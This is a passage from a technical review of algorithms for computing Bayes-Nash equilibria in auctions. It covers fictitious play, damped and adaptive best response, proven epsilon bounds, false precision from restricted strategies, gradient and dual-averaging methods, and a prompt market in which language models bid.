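The record converges to a distribution of bids, but many strategies can produce the same distribution. Suppose two bidders take part in two second-price auctions and can bid 0 or 1 in each. A bidder's type θ is uniform on [0,1], either item alone is worth θ to her, and both together are worth 1.4θ. Coin tosses settle ties. In equilibrium, types below about 0.475 bid 0 in both auctions, and types above 0.75 bid 1 in both. The types in between bid 1 in only one auction, half of them in the first and half in the second.

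An exact best response never splits the middle types in this way. If the record contains slightly more bids of 1 in the first auction, all the middle types choose the second, and soon afterwards they all choose the first. The record approaches an even split, but none of the best responses is close to an equilibrium. If both bidders used one of these best responses, a middle type could gain about 0.16 by moving to the other auction.

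Rabinovich and colleagues therefore construct a strategy from the record. They sort the bids by the slopes of their payoff lines and assign them to types in that order, from the flattest line for the lowest types to the steepest for the highest. Each bid gets an interval of types whose probability equals the bid's share of the record. In the example, the middle types up to about 0.61 bid 1 in one auction, and those above 0.61 bid 1 in the other. If the record converges, this construction gives a pure equilibrium in the limit, and the average gain from deviating goes to zero.

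The experiments used two auctions, with two, five or ten bidders and two, five or ten possible bids per auction. The items ranged from substitutes to complements. Each setting had 30 runs of 5,000 rounds, starting from random initial records. At the end of almost all runs, deviating would gain a bidder only a small share of the best possible payoff. With two possible bids per auction, all runs of a setting ended at the same distribution. With two bidders and two possible bids, the program's answer also matched an exact solution.

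The timing figures are averages over only the fastest 15 of each 30 runs, because a few runs took much longer or failed to get the gain below 1% within 2,500 rounds. Rabinovich and colleagues argue that a user can start many runs in parallel and keep the first to finish. That is a reasonable way to find one equilibrium, but the averages don't show how often a single run fails.

### Weights that adapt

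Bosshard and colleagues tested damped best response on 16 auctions with known equilibria. In each auction, two local bidders want one item each and a global bidder wants both. The 16 cases combine four payment rules, two distributions of the local bidders' values, and either independent values or a 50% chance that the two local values are identical. Under all four rules, the global bidder does best by bidding truthfully, so the program had to find only one bidding curve, which both local bidders use. The program ran 50 times on each auction with different random numbers and a target of ε = 0.00001 for every value.

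They compared a constant update weight of 0.5 with a weight that depends on how much a bidder could still gain. If l(v) is the possible gain for a bidder with value v, her weight is

w(v) = 0.2 + 0.5 · (2/π) · arctan(l(v)/(2ε)).

| Possible gain | Update weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| ε | 0.35 |
| 2ε | 0.45 |
| 10ε | 0.64 |
| much larger | close to 0.70 |

The adaptive weight reduced the average number of rounds from 8.4 to 5.9, and the average running time from 21.8 to 15.3 seconds.

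Larger steps may explain much of this improvement, since the adaptive weight is above 0.5 whenever the possible gain exceeds about 2.75ε. Near the best bid, the loss grows with the square of the error in the bid. If the best response stayed fixed, each round would therefore divide the loss by four with a weight of 0.5 and by about eleven with a weight of 0.7. Reducing the loss from 0.1 to 0.00001 would then take seven rounds with a weight of 0.5 and four with a weight of 0.7. Bosshard and colleagues did not test a constant weight of 0.7, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of adapting the weight from the effect of taking larger steps.

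They also counted the rounds afterwards, letting each run continue for a fixed, large number of rounds and then looking up when ε first fell below the target. In practice, a program has to determine when to stop while it is running. With the adaptive weight and their other improvements, the program took 6.1 rounds on average by their count. When it had to confirm the result before stopping, it took between 8.6 and 9.8, depending on how often it ran the check that needs more computation. All 800 runs of the complete program ended within 0.0038 of the known equilibrium bids.

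### Verifying the result

A program can use approximations freely during the search, as long as its final check measures the gain from deviating properly. That check must cover every bid a bidder could make and every value a bidder could have, including values between the grid points.

In the checks by Bosshard and colleagues described earlier, the check at 1,000 values gives only a lower limit on ε, while the step-function method gives an upper limit. The upper limit is proven, apart from small numerical errors in the payoffs and best responses.

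The proof needs many more grid points than the estimate because it allows for the difference in payoff between neighbouring points. A bidder's equilibrium payoff rises with her value at a rate equal to her chance of winning. If the highest types almost always win, points that are 0.001 apart therefore add about 0.001 to the upper limit, however good the strategies are. Bringing the upper limit below 0.00001 takes roughly 100,000 evenly spaced points. Bosshard and colleagues placed the points closer together at high values and needed 65,536. As they added points, the lower limit hardly changed and the upper limit fell towards it, so the quick estimate had been accurate in these auctions.

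The same method works in larger auctions, though less precisely. Bosshard and colleagues applied it to an auction with eight items and six bidders, each of whom wants two bundles. Each strategy maps two values to two bids, and each expected payoff is an average over ten unknown values. With a first-price rule, the search took 19 rounds, and search and verification together used 99 hours of processor time. With a more complicated payment rule, the search took seven rounds, but search and verification together used 12,613 hours. They proved that both results are 0.01-equilibria. The largest gains from deviating that they found were 0.0017 and 0.0005, respectively.

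### False precision

Any restriction on strategies, such as an assumed cap on bids, can make a poor answer look exact. Bosshard and colleagues call this false precision and illustrate it with a program that allows only truthful bids. Iterated best response then stops at once with ε = 0, because no other strategy is available. But in the uniform two-bidder auction, a bidder with value v could gain v²/4 by bidding half her value against a truthful rival, which is 0.25 at the highest value, v = 1.

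Less severe restrictions can cause the same problem. In Vickrey's auction, bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1] and bidder 2's on [0,2]. If each bidder must bid a fixed multiple of the value, there is an equilibrium in which bidder 1 bids 0.5 times her value and bidder 2 bids about 0.327 times his. No other multiple gives either bidder a higher average payoff, so the program reports ε = 0. But when bidder 2's value is 2, he bids 0.65, although bidder 1 never bids more than 0.5. He could bid 0.5, still win for certain, and pay 0.15 less. Averaged over his values, his gain from an unrestricted best response is about 0.04.

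The results for the eight-item auction also depend on restricting each bidder to bids on the two bundles she wants. A bid on an unwanted bundle can reduce her payment for a wanted one, and the proved bound of 0.01 does not cover such bids. Bosshard and colleagues considered it impractical to include every bundle, since the number of bundles doubles with each additional item.

The program allowed bids above value on the two bundles. If it had ruled them out, it would have missed the equilibrium under the more complicated payment rule, in which a global bidder with a very high value for one bundle bids more than her value for the other. She is unlikely to win the second bundle, but the inflated bid shifts part of her payment for the first onto the other winners.

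### Correlated values

Heymann and Mertikopoulos ran fictitious play on auctions with correlated values, in which nobody gets the item if there is a tie. In their benchmark, a coin toss determines whether both bidders draw their values uniformly from [0, 2/3] or from [1/3, 1]. The two draws are independent given the result of the toss, but a bidder with a value of 0.9 knows that her rival's value is at least 1/3.

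With a fair coin, Milgrom and Weber's formula gives the exact equilibrium. Bidders with values up to 1/3 bid half their value, as in the uniform auction. Above that, bids rise faster, and a bidder with a value of 1 bids 11/18, or about 0.61, instead of 0.5. Fictitious play reached ε = 0.000012 in the benchmark. It also ended with a small ε in 20 randomly generated auctions with correlated values drawn from finite lists.

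This ε is easier to reach than the one Bosshard and colleagues use, for two reasons. The definition compares only bids on the grid, so it leaves out any gain from bidding between grid points. The payoff formula also multiplies each type's payoff by that type's probability. If a bidder had 100 equally likely values, an ε of 0.000012 would allow her to gain 0.0012 by deviating once she knew her value. Heymann and Mertikopoulos do not claim that fictitious play converges in all first-price auctions.

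### Markets where AI models bid for prompts

Trivedi and colleagues used damped best response to predict how well a market would match users' prompts to AI models. They took 110 language models and more than 30,000 prompts from a public dataset. A model's value for a prompt is its estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a cost that grows with the model's size. The models bid in a first-price auction for each prompt.

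The program divides the prompts into 20 groups and solves each group separately. Within a group, it splits each model's values into five equally large ranges. A best response consists of one multiplier for each range, and the model's bid is its value times that multiplier. The models update in turn, using the update weight of 0.25 and the stopping rule described earlier, which checks only how far the bids have moved.

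With the resulting strategies, the auction achieved 99.2% of the highest possible total value. Sending every prompt in a group to the model that is best for that group on average would have achieved 89.4%.

To see whether other equilibria would be worse, Trivedi and colleagues solved each market again, this time using for each model the response that led to the lowest total value among those earning at least 95% of its best payoff. The full market still achieved 98.8%.

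The second solution should not have a higher total value than the first. When it did, they concluded that the program had not settled and dropped the market. In an experiment that barred weak models from bidding, this test removed up to 9% of the markets. The test can miss failures, because an unsettled market stays in the sample if its two totals happen to be in the expected order. The dropped markets may also differ from the rest in ways that affect the averages.

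Neither this test nor the stopping rule measures how much a model could gain by changing its bid. Play can move in small steps without being near an equilibrium, as in Shapley's cycle. The restriction to five multiples could also leave further gains undetected. Such errors matter less for total value than for predicted bids or revenue, because total value falls only when the wrong model wins.

### Gradient methods and dual averaging

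Computing a best response requires searching over all bids. Gradient methods only check whether a slightly higher or lower bid would be better, then move a small step in that direction. When a strategy assigns probabilities to bids, they can also shift some probability towards the bids that earn more.

Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, put values and bids on a grid and use dual averaging, which adds up what each bid would have earned in all rounds so far. In the version they concentrate on, a bid's probability is proportional to exp(η × total), where η is a step size. With two bidders, this is roughly a logit response to the average of past play, with noise level 1/(ηt) after t rounds, so it resembles smoothed fictitious play with noise that falls over time. Unlike fictitious play, which returns the average strategy,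 dual averaging returns the latest one.

Dual averaging came close to the known equilibria in a wide range of auctions and contests, and it solved symmetric standard models within seconds. If it converges to a pure strategy, that strategy is an equilibrium of the game on the grid. For single-item auctions, Bichler and colleagues also show that an equilibrium on the grid approximates an equilibrium of the continuous auction, if one exists.

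They report that other methods did about as well, including the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which moves part of the way from the current strategy to the one that would be best if payoffs were linear. A bidder's expected payoff is linear in her bid probabilities, so that strategy is an exact best response. The Frank-Wolfe algorithm is therefore damped best response applied to distributions of bids, and with weights of 1/(t + 1) it is fictitious play. The good results in these auctions are not specific to gradient methods.

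*Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) studies auctions in which each bidder receives a share of a resource equal to her share of all bids. In its simulations, best response converged fastest, followed by gradient steps and then dual averaging. The simulations also suggested that convergence can fail when some bidders use one method and the rest use another. A bidder's payoff in these auctions does not jump when her bid passes another, so best response avoids the main difficulty it has in first-price auctions.

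### A convergence proof for gradient steps

Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, prove that a gradient method converges in symmetric first-price auctions if all bidders share one strategy and update it together. In the uniform two-bidder auction, the slope of the expected payoff at the current bid s(v) is

−v + (v − s(v))/s′(v).

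The first term is the cost of paying more when she wins, which happens with probability v. The second is the benefit of winning more often. It is large where the bidding curve is flat, because a small increase in her bid there outbids many more rival types.

If the current strategy is s(v) = mv, the slope is v(1 − 2m)/m. A gradient step of size h therefore gives another straight line, with

m → m + h(1 − 2m)/m.

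Starting from m = 0.25 with h = 0.1, gradient steps move the multiplier to 0.45, 0.472, 0.484 and 0.491, approaching the equilibrium of 0.5. Iterated best response fails from the same start because half of the types bunch at a bid of 1/4. The gradient steps avoid this bunching by moving each type's bid in proportion to its value.

The proof tracks the largest difference, over all values, between the current bid and the equilibrium bid. In continuous time, this difference always shrinks. Where the difference is largest, the bidding curve has the same slope as the equilibrium curve, so following the slope of the payoff moves the bid back towards equilibrium. The full proof also covers curves with kinks and flat stretches, including the case where everyone starts by bidding zero.

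Standard proofs for gradient methods use the average squared error instead, which can grow in this auction. Suppose bidders bid 0.8v for values up to 1/2, and 0.3 + 0.2v for higher values. Bidders with high values already bid too much, but they gain from bidding even more because the bid curve is flat there. The average squared error therefore rises briefly, although the largest error does not.

For two bidders with uniform values, the largest error falls at least as fast as e^(−t). With n ≥ 3 bidders, it is only guaranteed to fall at a rate of order t^(−1/(n − 2)), and Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener show that convergence from some starting bids is this slow. With ten bidders, reducing the error tenfold can take 100 million times as long. Low types almost never win against nine rivals, so their payoffs hardly depend on their bids and the gradient barely changes those bids. An exact best response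 avoids this problem because it finds each type's best bid however small the payoff is. It reaches the equilibrium in one round from truthful bids, for any number of bidders.

It is still unknown whether bidders who update separately also converge. The proof does not directly apply to neural networks or to methods that adjust bid probabilities on a grid. Many learning methods guarantee only that no single bid would have earned more in hindsight. Bürgermeister and colleagues explain that this guarantee is too weak for the grid case, because in first-price auctions with some value distributions, outcomes far from equilibrium satisfy it however fine the grid is. They define a narrower set of outcomes that often excludes these, but they regard a full convergence theory as an open problem.

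A gradient method that adjusts bids also needs the final check over all bids, because a slope of zero shows only that small changes do not help. Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener give a game in which the method can settle on a strategy that is not an equilibrium.

### What the test cases can show

Bosshard and colleagues point out that their proof of a bound on ε applies to candidate strategies from any source. Once a program has proved such a bound for a particular auction, the result is as reliable as it would be if a convergence theorem existed. The bound does not show that the equilibrium is unique or that the program would succeed in another auction.

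Tests on auctions with known solutions can make the procedures look more reliable than they would be on a new auction. These auctions are simple enough to solve by hand, and Bosshard and colleagues chose 16 that each have a unique equilibrium. All 800 of their runs started from truthful bids, and runs of the same auction differed only in the random numbers used to estimate payoffs. The results are therefore good evidence that sampling noise does little harm, but they cover only 16 related auctions and one starting point.

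Random test cases avoid some of this selection, but 20 are too few to rule out occasional failure. If fictitious play failed in 14% of such auctions, it would still succeed in all 20 tests about 5% of the time. Even results from a much larger sample would apply only to auctions like those the random generator produces.

The procedures can be expected to fail in some auctions, because finding an equilibrium is computationally hard in several classes of first-price auctions with private information. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) interprets such results as evidence that gradient methods should converge slowly there, if at all. But a hardness result concerns the worst auctions in a class, which may be as specially constructed as the zero-sum games in which fictitious play is extremely slow. Programs can therefore succeed in almost every auction that researchers try, even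 if no fast method works for every auction in the class.
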